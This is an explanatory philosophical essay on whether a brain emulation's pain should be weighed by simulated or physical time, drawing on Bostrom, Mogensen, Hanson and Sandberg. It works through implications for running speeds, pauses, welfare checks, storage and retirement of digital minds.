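Passing the test would also not show whether the emulation experienced anything, because a defender of the fixed window predicts the same ratings. Silverstein (2015), in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, reproduced masking in a computer model of the cortex with both feedforward and feedback processing. That model would presumably pass at any speed, but few people would conclude that it had experienced seeing a disk.

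## Which duration sets the moral weight of an experience

Suppose a ten-minute headache feels the same to an emulation at every speed. People could still disagree about how much it matters.

If simulated time sets the weight of a pain, the headache is equally bad at every speed, and an emulation running at k = 1000 can undergo a thousand simulated hours of pain in one physical hour. If physical time sets the weight, the slow emulation's headache is a thousand times worse than a person's because it lasts a thousand times as long, though each physical hour of pain is equally bad at every speed.

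### The case for subjective time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which says that where the duration of an experience matters for its own sake, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for the principle, but their examples give it some appeal. An upload (their word for an emulated person) running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1000) could finish the newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped mug fell to the floor. If a judge sentenced it to four years in prison, it would experience 4,000 years if the sentence were measured by our clocks, but would be out in a day and a half if the sentence were measured in its own subjective time. They also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent to relieve than a human's. At k = 1000, a minute's delay would mean another minute of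 pain for the human and nearly 17 hours for the AI.

Bostrom had already argued for a similar principle about desires in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006). He assumes that satisfying desires is good and asks whether a desire's duration affects its weight. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice always wants a certain wall to be yellow, while Bob wants it blue for an hour and then green for an hour. Someone who will paint the wall after they have both died, and who cares only about their desires, should choose yellow. Bostrom explains this by dividing each life into one-minute segments of equal weight. Yellow has 120 segments in its favour, while blue and green have 60 each.

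He measures a desire's duration in subjective time because, if physical time counted, an upload could give its desires as much weight as it liked by having someone suspend it for long enough. Similarly, someone who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for many millennia and wake with a desire that outweighed everybody else's objections. Bostrom adds that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between clock cycles, so slowness shouldn't add weight either.

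The argument from long pauses isn't decisive for pain, because a defender of physical time can agree that a pause adds nothing and count only the physical time during which someone is in pain. The comparison between slow and pausing uploads challenges that view more. In a comment on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his own argument, a reader points out that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it, but only lengthens the wait before the next round of signals. The reader thinks this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. If the emulation feels nothing while the chip waits, it spends the same physical time in pain at both clock speeds, so the headache would have the same weight even for someone who counts physical time. But this applies only to machines that are slow because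 they stand idle, not to an analogue machine with slower circuits.

Bostrom's conclusion is also harder to accept for desires than for pains. A commenter replying to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines two people who have the same preferences and live nearly identical lives over the same years, except that one experiences everything at twice the subjective rate. Both want to marry and have children, and both want there to be less suffering in the world. It would be strange if these desires mattered twice as much for the faster person. Pain seems different because the experience itself is what makes it bad.

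Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give a formula for the subjective duration of an experience:

duration = wall-clock time × speed of computation

They tentatively propose this, and also that running the same computation in half the time gives the same quantity and quality of experience. If k is the speed, then T_sim = k × T_phys, where T_sim is simulated time and T_phys is physical time. Speed here has to mean how much simulated time passes per second of physical time, not how many operations the computer performs per second. A program that makes four passes through each simulated millisecond to solve an equation does more computing than one that needs a single pass, but it doesn't simulate any more of the emulation's life.

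The formula has large consequences if fast digital minds are possible. In a 2021 paper that Mogensen discusses, Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have superhuman capacities for welfare and account for most future wellbeing, partly because they could run faster than brains. At Hanson's figure of a million times the speed of a brain, an hour of physical time would contain 114 years of experience.

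Animals raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Jason Schukraft, whose research influenced how Rethink Priorities weighs the welfare of different species, has argued that some animals may experience more subjective time per hour than we do. Part of his evidence is the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady. This is about 60 flickers per second for people, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. If subjective time were proportional to this frequency, an hour of pain would feel nearly ten times as long to the flycatcher as to the turtle.

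Schukraft defends the moral importance of subjective time by comparing duration with intensity. The same electric shock can hurt one animal more than another, and the amount of pain matters, not the voltage. He asks why we shouldn't treat duration the same way. Mogensen replies that the comparison supports timing the sensation rather than its cause, and that we can do this with a clock. If you touch a hot stove, for example, how long the burning sensation lasts matters more than how long your hand was on the stove. I find this a convincing reply to the analogy, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure.

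Their disagreement is partly one of degree. In 2020 Schukraft gave a 70 per cent probability that the rate of subjective experience differs between species in morally relevant ways. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, mainly because he doubts that differences in rate matter morally.

### Felt duration is not the only kind of subjective duration

Bostrom, both alone and with Yudkowsky, uses "subjective time" to mean the amount of experience a mind has, rather than how long an interval feels. For an emulation, this is close to simulated time. Bostrom says that if time seems to pass faster when we are happy, that is no reason to discount the desires we have then. He and Yudkowsky similarly deny that a drug that makes thoughts race would change the rate of subjective time.

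Felt duration, Mogensen's main target, could also matter, and it might explain a puzzle about pain and pleasure. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld claims that intense happiness doesn't compensate for suffering of the same intensity and length. Mogensen points out that time tends to seem slower when we're in pain and faster when we feel pleasure. If felt duration matters, and Mayerfeld was thinking of clock time, the suffering would be worse because it felt longer.

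To decide whether felt duration matters, Mogensen examines two accounts of what it consists of. He finds both plausible and argues that, on either one, making a pain feel longer wouldn't by itself make it worse.

### Felt duration as the speed of thought

People in mortal danger often report that time slowed down. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and to whom the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such experiences by proposing that thought speeds up. We are aware of our thoughts as well as events around us, so if our thoughts speed up, events seem slow by comparison. Phillips thinks we notice the speed of our thoughts directly. Arstila thinks we notice it through what we can do, for instance by finding that we can shift our attention or start new actions more often.

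An experiment by Stetson and colleagues (2007) fits this account. They tested people during a frightening free fall and found no evidence that the fall helped them make out faster visual changes. We should expect this result if danger speeds up thought but not perception.

Mogensen argues that racing thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse. They could make it worse indirectly, since people who dwell on a pain or expect it to grow often feel it more intensely, but his question is about duration when intensity stays the same. If two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, it seems irrelevant that the sufferer's thoughts raced during one of them.

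One could object that this description makes felt duration seem unimportant only because it is so dry. Describing pain in terms of neurons would make pain seem unimportant too, and pain obviously matters. Mogensen answers that there is a gap between facts about neurons and how pain feels, whereas Arstila and Phillips explain one kind of experience in terms of another. We also know very well what pain is like, but we understand felt duration poorly without some account of it.

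Emulations further support his argument. Arstila and Phillips explain felt duration by the ratio of the speed of thought to the speed of perceived events. This ratio stays the same if a virtual world changes speed with the emulation. If an engineer instead connects the emulation to a live camera at k = 1000, a falling mug will seem extremely slow, because the emulation now thinks much faster than the mug falls. But the switch shouldn't make the emulation's headache a thousand times worse, because nothing about the headache has changed.

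The account also makes different kinds of mind hard to compare, because it requires measuring how much thinking occurs during an event, and Mogensen doubts that there is a natural unit for this. Comparing very different minds might be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This difficulty doesn't arise when comparing one emulation at two speeds, because it thinks the same thoughts in both runs.

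### Felt duration as a number of frames

Carla Merino-Rajme, another philosopher, bases felt duration on perception. She holds that experience comes in discrete frames, which she calls quanta, and that whatever a single frame contains feels one unit long. An event feels longer if it takes up more frames. If each frame corresponds to a 450 ms integration window, like those Herzog and colleagues propose, a ten-minute headache contains about 1,333 frames.

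Merino-Rajme thinks we form a rough impression of this number, as we might estimate the number of people in a room at a glance. Mogensen doubts that most of us are aware of frames at all. He suggests that the number itself could determine felt duration, and that we might notice a change in it only because we started to see quicker or slower events than usual.

Mogensen rejects the intuitive view that a pain with more frames is worse because each frame adds another piece of pain. Even if our own experience is discrete, he thinks a mind with continuous experience is possible, and counting frames gives absurd results for such a mind. If we say it has a single experience between waking and falling asleep, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second. If we say it has infinitely many frames, any brief pain outweighs a human lifetime of agony. So we need a reason to think that dividing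 a pain into more frames makes it worse.

Finer detail might be such a reason. Suppose a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and the badness of each moment is the square of its intensity. For a mind that feels each change, the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. A mind with longer frames might feel a constant 5, with a badness of 25. The argument assumes that badness rises faster than intensity, which some philosophers accept, and that longer frames average out the pain, which Mogensen calls conjecture. It also gives no reason to think that more frames would make a steady pain worse.

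More frames might also fill gaps in experience. Suppose each percept of pain lasts x ms, followed by y ms without any experience. The pain then fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. If the gaps shrink and the percepts stay the same length, more of each minute contains pain. But pain can't fill more than the whole minute, so the greatest possible increase is

1 ÷ [x/(x + y)] = (x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

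If percepts last 50 ms and gaps last 400 ms, more frames can make a minute of pain at most nine times worse. To make it a thousand times worse, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the percepts, so each percept in a 450 ms cycle would last only 0.45 ms. Mogensen concludes that gaps are unlikely to justify giving an hour of a fast digital mind's pain millions of times the weight of an hour of ours.

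For a fast emulation, even the factor of nine overstates the difference, because uniform scaling shortens the percepts as well as the gaps. At k = 1000, a 50 ms percept lasts 0.05 ms and a 400 ms gap lasts 0.4 ms, so pain still fills one-ninth of the time. A wall-clock hour contains a thousand times as many percepts, but they still add up to 400 seconds. On this explanation, a wall-clock hour of the fast emulation's pain is as bad as an hour of a person's.

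The explanation also measures pain by the physical time it fills, so it doesn't support the idea that felt duration matters. A reader of Mogensen's summary suggests a defence of counting frames. If percepts took no time, we could measure the pain only by counting them, so twice as many percepts would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen wonders whether this reflects a more general oddity about things that exist but have zero size. The case doesn't arise under recurrent processing theory, because an exchange of signals always takes some time.

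### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people find the case for subjective time most convincing when they imagine one life run at several speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from birth to death. Engineers use the recordings to build simulations of her life, some of which take decades to run and others less than an hour. If Simone lived to 80, a one-hour run would require k to be about 700,000. If each simulation is conscious and has all of her experiences, it seems natural to say that her pains and pleasures add as much to each simulated life as they did to hers, however fast it runs. In that case physical duration can't be the right measure, and felt duration looks like the obvious alternative.

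Mogensen rejects the claim that these lives are equally good. One argument for the claim is that neither Simone nor her copies could tell their experiences apart. But experiences unfold over time, so we have to decide which moments to compare. One hour after each life begins, Simone is a newborn, while a fast copy may already be dead. Their experiences match if we compare moments at which each has lived through the same amount of subjective time, but according to Mogensen, this already assumes that subjective time is what matters.

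Two pains may be indistinguishable without being equally bad, if experiences count as indistinguishable whenever their moments can be matched so that the subject can't tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen's example is a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds. It feels a constant pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. If we match each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one, the mind can't tell any pair apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

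The example refutes that argument, but it isn't an example of one mind running at two speeds. At every moment in both cases, the mind is aware of the same few milliseconds, which suggests that it runs at the same speed in both, but for twice as long in one. Measured in simulated time, the two-second pain would also be twice as bad.

A defender of simulated time can instead match moments by brain state. Each state of Simone's brain has a counterpart in every simulation of her life, in the same order. If conscious pain requires continuing recurrent exchange, the one-second and two-second pains don't match in this way, because the longer one includes twice as many exchanges. Bostrom makes a similar point about a meditator who holds a single idea in mind for an hour. Her mental state barely changes, but her neurons stay active, so subjective time still passes.

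This way of matching moments doesn't depend on how long anything feels, but it assumes that two lives with the same brain states in the same order are equally good, even if the states last longer in one of them. Someone who thinks physical duration matters would reject that assumption.

The other argument Mogensen considers starts from the premise that every copy performs the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of its steps but not their length. If the mind is a computation of this kind, elapsed time might seem irrelevant to the value of its experiences. Mogensen replies that the model's omission of time doesn't show that time is irrelevant to the mind. Experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves time out is presumably incomplete.

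### Two brains without computation

The commenter who imagined two people with the same preferences also tried to defend the argument without appealing to computation. In this version, two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between neurons' impulses are half as long, so the events take half the time. The commenter thinks any plausible theory should give the pleasures and pains in the two brains the same value. *The subject in subjective time* uses similar cases, in which all of a mind's functions slow down or speed up, to argue that subjective time exists and is distinct from objective time.

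Mogensen replies that the Turing machine argument has a problem shared by any model, computational or not, that lists a series of mental states without their durations: it leaves something out. We shouldn't conclude that durations are irrelevant just because we chose not to model them. When the commenter asks what such a model fails to explain, Mogensen answers that it fails to explain the fact that experience unfolds in time.

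This is a fair reply to anyone who reasons from a model without time. But the commenter's description of the two brains includes time, since it specifies that every delay in one is half as long as in the other. The scaling equation for a cortex also includes time, since it contains every rate and delay. Someone can account for all these durations and still judge that the two brains' pains are equally bad. Mogensen acknowledges that he has no positive argument against this judgement. He thinks its defenders need a different reason for it, and that his paper as a whole suggests they don't have one.

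His other arguments still apply, but they don't support using physical duration. Both brains have the same speed of thought relative to perceived events and the same number of frames in each pain. If neither of these matters in itself, then two possible reasons for treating the pains as equal are bad ones, but that doesn't give us a reason to treat them as unequal.

Mogensen tests whether felt duration matters by describing racing thoughts in plain terms, and finds that they don't seem to make a pain worse. We should apply the same test to physical duration. In equally plain terms, the slower brain goes through the same events, but each takes twice as long. People disagree about whether that seems worse. We are used to thinking that longer pains are worse, but in every pain we have known, more clock time has also meant more brain activity, so we can't use our intuitions about ordinary pains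 to determine which of the two matters.

The commenter admits that the two brains might be possible only through relativity. That wouldn't provide a test, because each brain would still run at normal speed as measured by a clock beside it. An analogue copy of a brain that ran at twice the normal speed would come closer to a test, for anyone who accepts that such a machine could feel pain.

### Perhaps neither duration matters

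In the 2023 version of his paper, Mogensen suggests that felt duration and physical duration might both be unimportant in themselves. A pain's length may usually indicate some other property that makes the pain worse but has nothing essentially to do with time. Experiences that involve the same computation might share this property even if they take different amounts of time. All of Simone's copies could then have equally good lives, even if felt duration doesn't matter in itself. Mogensen doesn't identify the property, and he left the suggestion out of the version published in 2025.

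Geoffrey Lee raises a different objection, that there may be no felt duration to measure. According to Mogensen, Lee's *Subjective duration* (2013) rejects several attempts to define felt duration by how densely a mind processes information. If Lee is right, and we also can't add up the felt durations of an experience's brief parts as Mogensen proposes, then a ten-minute headache has no felt duration to which we could apply the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time.

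Lee's doubt is less of a problem when we compare a single emulation at different speeds. We can tell that two chains are equally long without a ruler if their links match one for one. Likewise, if every brief part of the headache feels the same at k = 0.001 as at k = 1, the two headaches match even if there is no unit for their experienced length. We would need such a unit to compare the emulation's headache with a bird's.

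### Units that recurrent processing theory could supply

Recurrent processing theory explains when a percept becomes conscious, but not how long it feels. Lamme's evidence comes from vision, so applying the theory to a headache requires assuming that pain also becomes conscious through recurrent exchange. With that assumption, we could measure the amount of pain in simulated seconds, completed feedback exchanges or percepts. Any of these might be the deeper property Mogensen had in mind.

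Suppose the headache lasts S simulated seconds and contains r exchanges and p percepts per simulated second. It takes S/k seconds of physical time. In each physical second, the emulation gets through k simulated seconds, kr exchanges and kp percepts. Multiplying by the physical duration gives

k × S/k = S,  kr × S/k = rS,  kp × S/k = pS

The speed factor cancels in every case. The table gives the totals for the ten-minute headache, using the earlier example of a signal that takes 16.3 ms to travel from one neuron to another and back, and one percept per 450 ms.

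| Amount of headache | k = 0.001 | k = 1 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical seconds | 600,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Simulated seconds | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Round trips between the two neurons | about 36,800 | about 36,800 | about 36,800 |
| Percepts | about 1,333 | about 1,333 | about 1,333 |

The totals would match even if exchanges and percepts came at irregular intervals, because each run contains every event in the simulated headache exactly once. So a recurrent processing theorist can compare one emulation at two speeds without choosing a unit, since all three units give the same answer and only physical time gives a different one.

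The choice does matter when we compare different minds. In the round trip above, the signal spends 12 ms travelling and the second neuron takes 4.3 ms to respond. If a mouse's brain differed from ours only in being a tenth as long, travel would take 1.2 ms and the whole trip 5.5 ms. A minute of pain would then contain about three times as many exchanges for the mouse as for us, but the same number of seconds. It might contain more, fewer or equally many percepts, depending on how long a mouse's percepts last.

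An engineer could create a similar difference within one emulation by halving its feedback delays and changing nothing else. Each round trip would take 10.3 ms, so a ten-minute headache would contain 58 per cent more round trips. This isn't uniform scaling, and the altered emulation might no longer think or feel as the original did.

Exchanges of signals between neurons seem to be the unit closest to what Lamme thinks makes a percept conscious, but a larger brain has more of them happening at the same time. If we add them all up, its pains count for more even when they last no longer, so the total depends on brain size as well as duration. More exchange might also make an experience clearer or stronger without making it longer.

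Counting percepts avoids that problem and fits Lamme's view that consciousness comes in snapshots, but we would need a way to count them in other species. Flicker thresholds don't give a direct count, because a human threshold of 60 flickers per second would suggest a frame every 17 ms, far shorter than a 450 ms integration window.

Simulated seconds are easy to count, but they don't measure what Schukraft has in mind. At k = 1, an emulated flycatcher and an emulated person both get through one simulated second per physical second, so a minute of pain would count as the same duration for both, however differently they perceive time. An AI that doesn't copy a brain also has no biological time constants that would define a simulated second. We could run it twice as fast and say that it gets through twice as much in an hour, but we couldn't convert that into human seconds without first finding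 something else to count.

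## Choosing to slow, speed up or pause an emulation

Whoever runs an emulation has to choose its speed before anyone has settled which duration determines a pain's moral weight. Suppose a fault in the emulation's simulated body is about to give it a severe headache that will last one simulated hour. That hour takes about 42 days at k = 0.001 and 3.6 seconds at k = 1000.

If simulated time determines the moral weight, the operator can choose the speed by cost or convenience. If physical time does, she should run the hour as fast as the hardware allows. A defender of the fixed window would recommend running it slowly, expecting the slow run to contain no pain.

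Stopping the machine before the headache starts prevents the headache for as long as the machine stays off, whichever duration counts. Stopping it halfway through leaves half an hour of pain for when it restarts, because the emulation resumes in the same state. A pause therefore doesn't treat the headache, but it gives an engineer as much time as she needs to find a treatment. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging how emulated animals are treated by analogy with real ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving them virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. Either would be better than the headache at any speed, although an emulation without a pain system is no longer a faithful copy.

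### Expected weight

Suppose the operator can't remove the pain and is unsure which duration counts. Let p be her credence that simulated time sets the weight and 1 − p her credence that physical time does. If an hour of pain at k = 1 has a weight of 1 on both views, the expected weight of one simulated hour is

E(k) = p × 1 + (1 − p)/k

At p = 0.9, this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 1000 = 100.9 for the slow run and 0.9 + 0.1/1000, or about 0.9, for the fast one. Although she thinks physical time probably doesn't matter, a one-in-ten chance of a thousandfold increase makes the slow run about a hundred times worse than a run at normal speed. Even at p = 0.999, the slow run has about twice the weight of the normal one. Speeding up makes much less difference, because the expected weight can never fall below p.

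The fixed window hardly changes this. If she also gives a probability q to the slow run containing no experience, the run's expected weight falls to 100.9 × (1 − q), which is below 1 only if q is above 99 per cent.

The figure of 100.9 holds only if the two views agree about pain at k = 1. If they agree at some other speed k₀, the formula becomes p + (1 − p) × k₀/k.

| Speed at which the views agree | One hour at k = 0.001 | At k = 1 | At k = 1000 |
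|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ = 0.001 | 1 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| k₀ = 1 | 100.9 | 1 | about 0.9 |
| k₀ = 1000 | 100,000.9 | 100.9 | 1 |

It seems natural for us to choose k₀ = 1, because we know how bad pain is from pains at that speed. An emulation that had always run at k = 1000 could just as naturally choose k₀ = 1000 for the same reason. With the same credence of 0.9, it would conclude that a human's hour of pain is 100.9 times as bad as its own, while a human using k₀ = 1 would put the ratio at only 1.1.

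The slow run is the worst in every row, and the operator can reach that conclusion without choosing k₀. If simulated time counts, the slow run is as bad as the others, and if physical time counts, it is worse. She needs to know the size of the difference only when avoiding the slow run costs more. The first two rows would give her different answers about whether to pay ten times as much for faster hardware, and neither view of moral weight determines which row she should use.

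### When the clock on the wall sets the limit

So far the headache has lasted one simulated hour whatever the operator did. Suppose instead that it will continue until an engineer repairs the fault, and that the repair takes a fixed amount of physical time. The operator then needs the expected weight of each physical hour, which is k times the earlier figure:

k × E(k) = pk + (1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and the views agreeing at k = 1, a physical hour has a weight of about 0.1 at k = 0.001, 1 at k = 1 and 900.1 at k = 1000, so the fast run is now by far the worst. The two results are consistent because one physical hour contains 3.6 simulated seconds of pain in the slow emulation and a thousand simulated hours in the fast one.

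An operator who expects a pain to end by itself at a certain point in the simulation should therefore avoid slowing the emulation. If the pain will last until someone outside the simulation intervenes, she should slow the emulation or, better, pause it. During a week-long repair, an emulation at k = 0.001 would have about ten simulated minutes of headache, and a paused one would have none.

### Noticing distress in time

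An overseer has to notice an emulation's distress before intervening. If that takes ten minutes, an emulation at k = 1000 will have suffered for almost seven simulated days, and one at Hanson's upper figure of a million will have suffered for 19 years. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations will typically run at a thousand times human speed, so a delay of simulated days would be ordinary.

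Limits on running time that count physical hours would not protect a fast emulation. At k = 1000, a laboratory allowed one hour of testing a day could put it through about 42 simulated days in that hour. If a rule instead required a welfare check at least once every simulated hour, a check would be due after every 3.6 seconds of running time. If a human took ten minutes over each check and the machine stopped meanwhile, every simulated hour would take 603.6 seconds. The average speed would fall to about k = 6, which would remove nearly all the advantage of a fast machine.

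The inspector could be a digital mind too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one with full access to private hardware that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories of the visit, so that no legitimately private information leaks. They also think digital minds may need something like child protective services. An inspector at k = 1000 could spend ten of its own minutes on each check in 0.6 physical seconds, which would keep the average speed at about k = 857. But the inspector would also live through simulated hours, so somebody would have to look after its welfare.

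A limit in simulated hours needs a reliable record of simulated time, including any run that the operator later deletes. It would also allow pain to last 42 physical days at k = 0.001, where that is how long one simulated hour takes. A cautious regulator could stop a painful test after one simulated hour or one physical hour, whichever came first. At k = 0.001, the test would end after 3.6 simulated seconds. This protects the emulation on both views of moral weight, and the regulator doesn't have to decide how to compare them.

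The choice of clock affects another of Bostrom and Shulman's recommendations. They want digital minds to spend an overwhelming portion of their subjective time above a "zero point" between good and bad experience, and no time far below it. Suppose an emulation has 99 pleasant simulated hours and one mildly painful one. By its own clock, it spends 1 per cent of its time below zero. If the operator runs the pleasant hours at k = 1 and the painful one at k = 0.001, the emulation spends 91 per cent of its physical time below zero.

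An emulation in a closed virtual world can't detect a change of speed, so it can't complain about one. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase an emulation or change its mental states. For Chomanski, someone is less vulnerable if several independent parties can supply what they need, and if whoever supplies it has less freedom to withhold it. He concludes that competing institutions would probably protect emulations better than a single central authority. A right to move to another host would fit this proposal, but a paused emulation couldn't use it, so someone else would have to act on its behalf.

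### Slow running as a cheap retirement

An emulation may also have to choose its own speed, because speed costs money. Hanson expects retired emulations to run slowly for this reason. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running at half the speed needs about half the computing power but roughly the same amount of memory. If c is the yearly cost of computing at k = 1 and m is the yearly cost of memory, the total is

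yearly cost = ck + m

Slowing down saves money until the two terms are about equal, at k = m/c. Below that speed, most of the cost is storage, and slowing down further soon stops being worthwhile. Using Grace's figures for the brain, Hanson estimates this speed at between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. At that middle speed, an emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have lived for about a year, and a hundred milliseconds of recurrent processing would take 32 years.

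A calendar year at low speed is cheap because little is simulated in it. Dividing the yearly cost by k gives c + m/k for each simulated year, which is never less than c. Fixed savings therefore buy about the same amount of simulated life at k = 0.001 as at k = 1, spread over a thousand times as many calendar years. If simulated time sets the value of a life, the slow retiree gains little except the chance to see the distant future. If physical time sets it, a contented calendar year at k = 0.001 is as good as one at k = 1 and costs about a thousandth as much, so a charity that accepted this view would slow every happy emulation in its care almost to a standstill.

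The retiree also faces more danger per year of its own life. Suppose the society that maintains it has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. The society would last a thousand years on average, which gives the retiree a thousand years of life at k = 1 but only one at k = 0.001. Bostrom and Shulman add that wars and revolutions might come at their usual intervals but on digital timescales. If a society of emulations at k = 1000 had a revolution once a century by its own clock, one would occur every 36.5 days of physical time, or about every 53 minutes of the slow retiree's own time.

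Grace remarks that at the slowest speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, who have little awareness of the living and little influence over them. Faster emulations could talk to these retirees with some difficulty, but would usually be wise to ignore them.

### Anaesthesia, storage and death

A short pause resembles a general anaesthetic. If the emulation feels nothing while the machine is stopped, it loses awareness and regains it with its memories intact. Bostrom and Shulman similarly liken a person's survival as an emulation to waking from a coma. A pause is milder than a coma in one respect, because a coma patient's body keeps ageing, whereas an emulation restarted after 30 years is no older than when it stopped. But unlike a patient whose anaesthetic wears off, a paused emulation depends on somebody else to restart it.

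If nobody ever restarts a paused emulation, it loses the rest of its life, as it would in death. Sandberg told Live Science that death is always "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". By that standard, a stored emulation isn't dead while a readable copy exists and someone could run it. But a copy with a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium. Storing an emulation indefinitely, with no date for review, could therefore amount to letting it die without anyone having to decide that it should.

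Sandberg also describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its most recent memories. How much it loses depends on its speed. If the operator makes a backup every midnight and the machine fails just before the next one, an emulation at k = 0.001 loses 86 seconds of its life. At k = 1000 it loses 2.7 years, which might include a major event such as a marriage. Operators would need to schedule backups by the emulation's clock rather than their own.

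For the most advanced current AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing each instance's full state when its operator ends it, so that people could later revive it and improve its existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this. At Hanson's middle estimate, running a brain emulation at k = 1 costs ten billion times as much as storing it, so 0.1 per cent of the cost of one hour's running would pay for more than a thousand years of storage. At the end of his range where storage is most expensive relative to running, it would pay for about six weeks.

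If storing the end state is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman would keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly, such as the original model, the random seeds and the inputs. This is worse for a conscious emulation, because recovering the final state would mean running its life again from the scan onwards, including all its pain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience, so keeping the final state would be much kinder to an emulation with a miserable past.

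Sandberg raises a harder case, in which early, flawed scans produce brain-damaged emulations. He thinks people would have a duty to look after these emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. It is uncertain whether people could store them while trying to make a better version. Storage would at least end any suffering without ruling out a later repair. But a better version made from a new scan might be a different individual, and the damaged one would remain in storage, unrepaired.

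### Harm without experience

A pause can harm an emulation even if it feels nothing during it. A patient who wakes in perfect health after ten years in a coma has still been harmed, because her children have grown up without her, her husband may have remarried, and someone else has taken over the work she was halfway through. An emulation paused for ten years could lose all of this too, even though, unlike her, it loses none of its remaining years.

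Some of the harm from a pause comes after the restart, as grief or loneliness, and people with any view of moral weight can count it. Other harm may never be felt by anyone. Suppose an emulation plans to make peace with its dying father, but an operator pauses it the day before they are due to talk. The father dies, and nobody ever restarts the emulation. Someone who thinks only experiences matter can object that the emulation missed good ones, but can't count the failed reconciliation as a further harm, as someone who thinks relationships and plans matter in themselves could. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument that a pause adds no weight to a desire, because a pause can still prevent the desire from being fulfilled.

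Running an emulation at the wrong speed causes losses similar to those from pausing it. At k = 0.001, a friend with 40 years to live would die after about two weeks of the emulation's time. At k = 1000, the emulation would wait eleven months of its own time while the friend slept for a night. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg asked whether human emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can deal properly with non-digital society. He called this a question of "time-rate rights".

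Such a right would be most useful if it let the emulation run at k = 1 when it wants to, without requiring it to stay there. An emulation whose friends all live at k = 1000 would miss almost a week of their lives during a ten-minute conversation at k = 1 with a human doctor. It needs to keep pace with the people who matter to it, and they may not all live at one speed. For the same reason, pausing a whole virtual town is less harmful than pausing one resident. The neighbours stop and restart together, so their friendships and plans survive, and they lose only their ties to the world outside.

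A paused emulation might prefer not to restart if the outside world has changed, but nobody can ask it without restarting it. An instruction written beforehand would help, as it does for patients who lose consciousness. It could name someone to decide and describe the circumstances in which the emulation would want to wake. After a long enough pause, though, that person may be dead and the circumstances described may no longer make sense.
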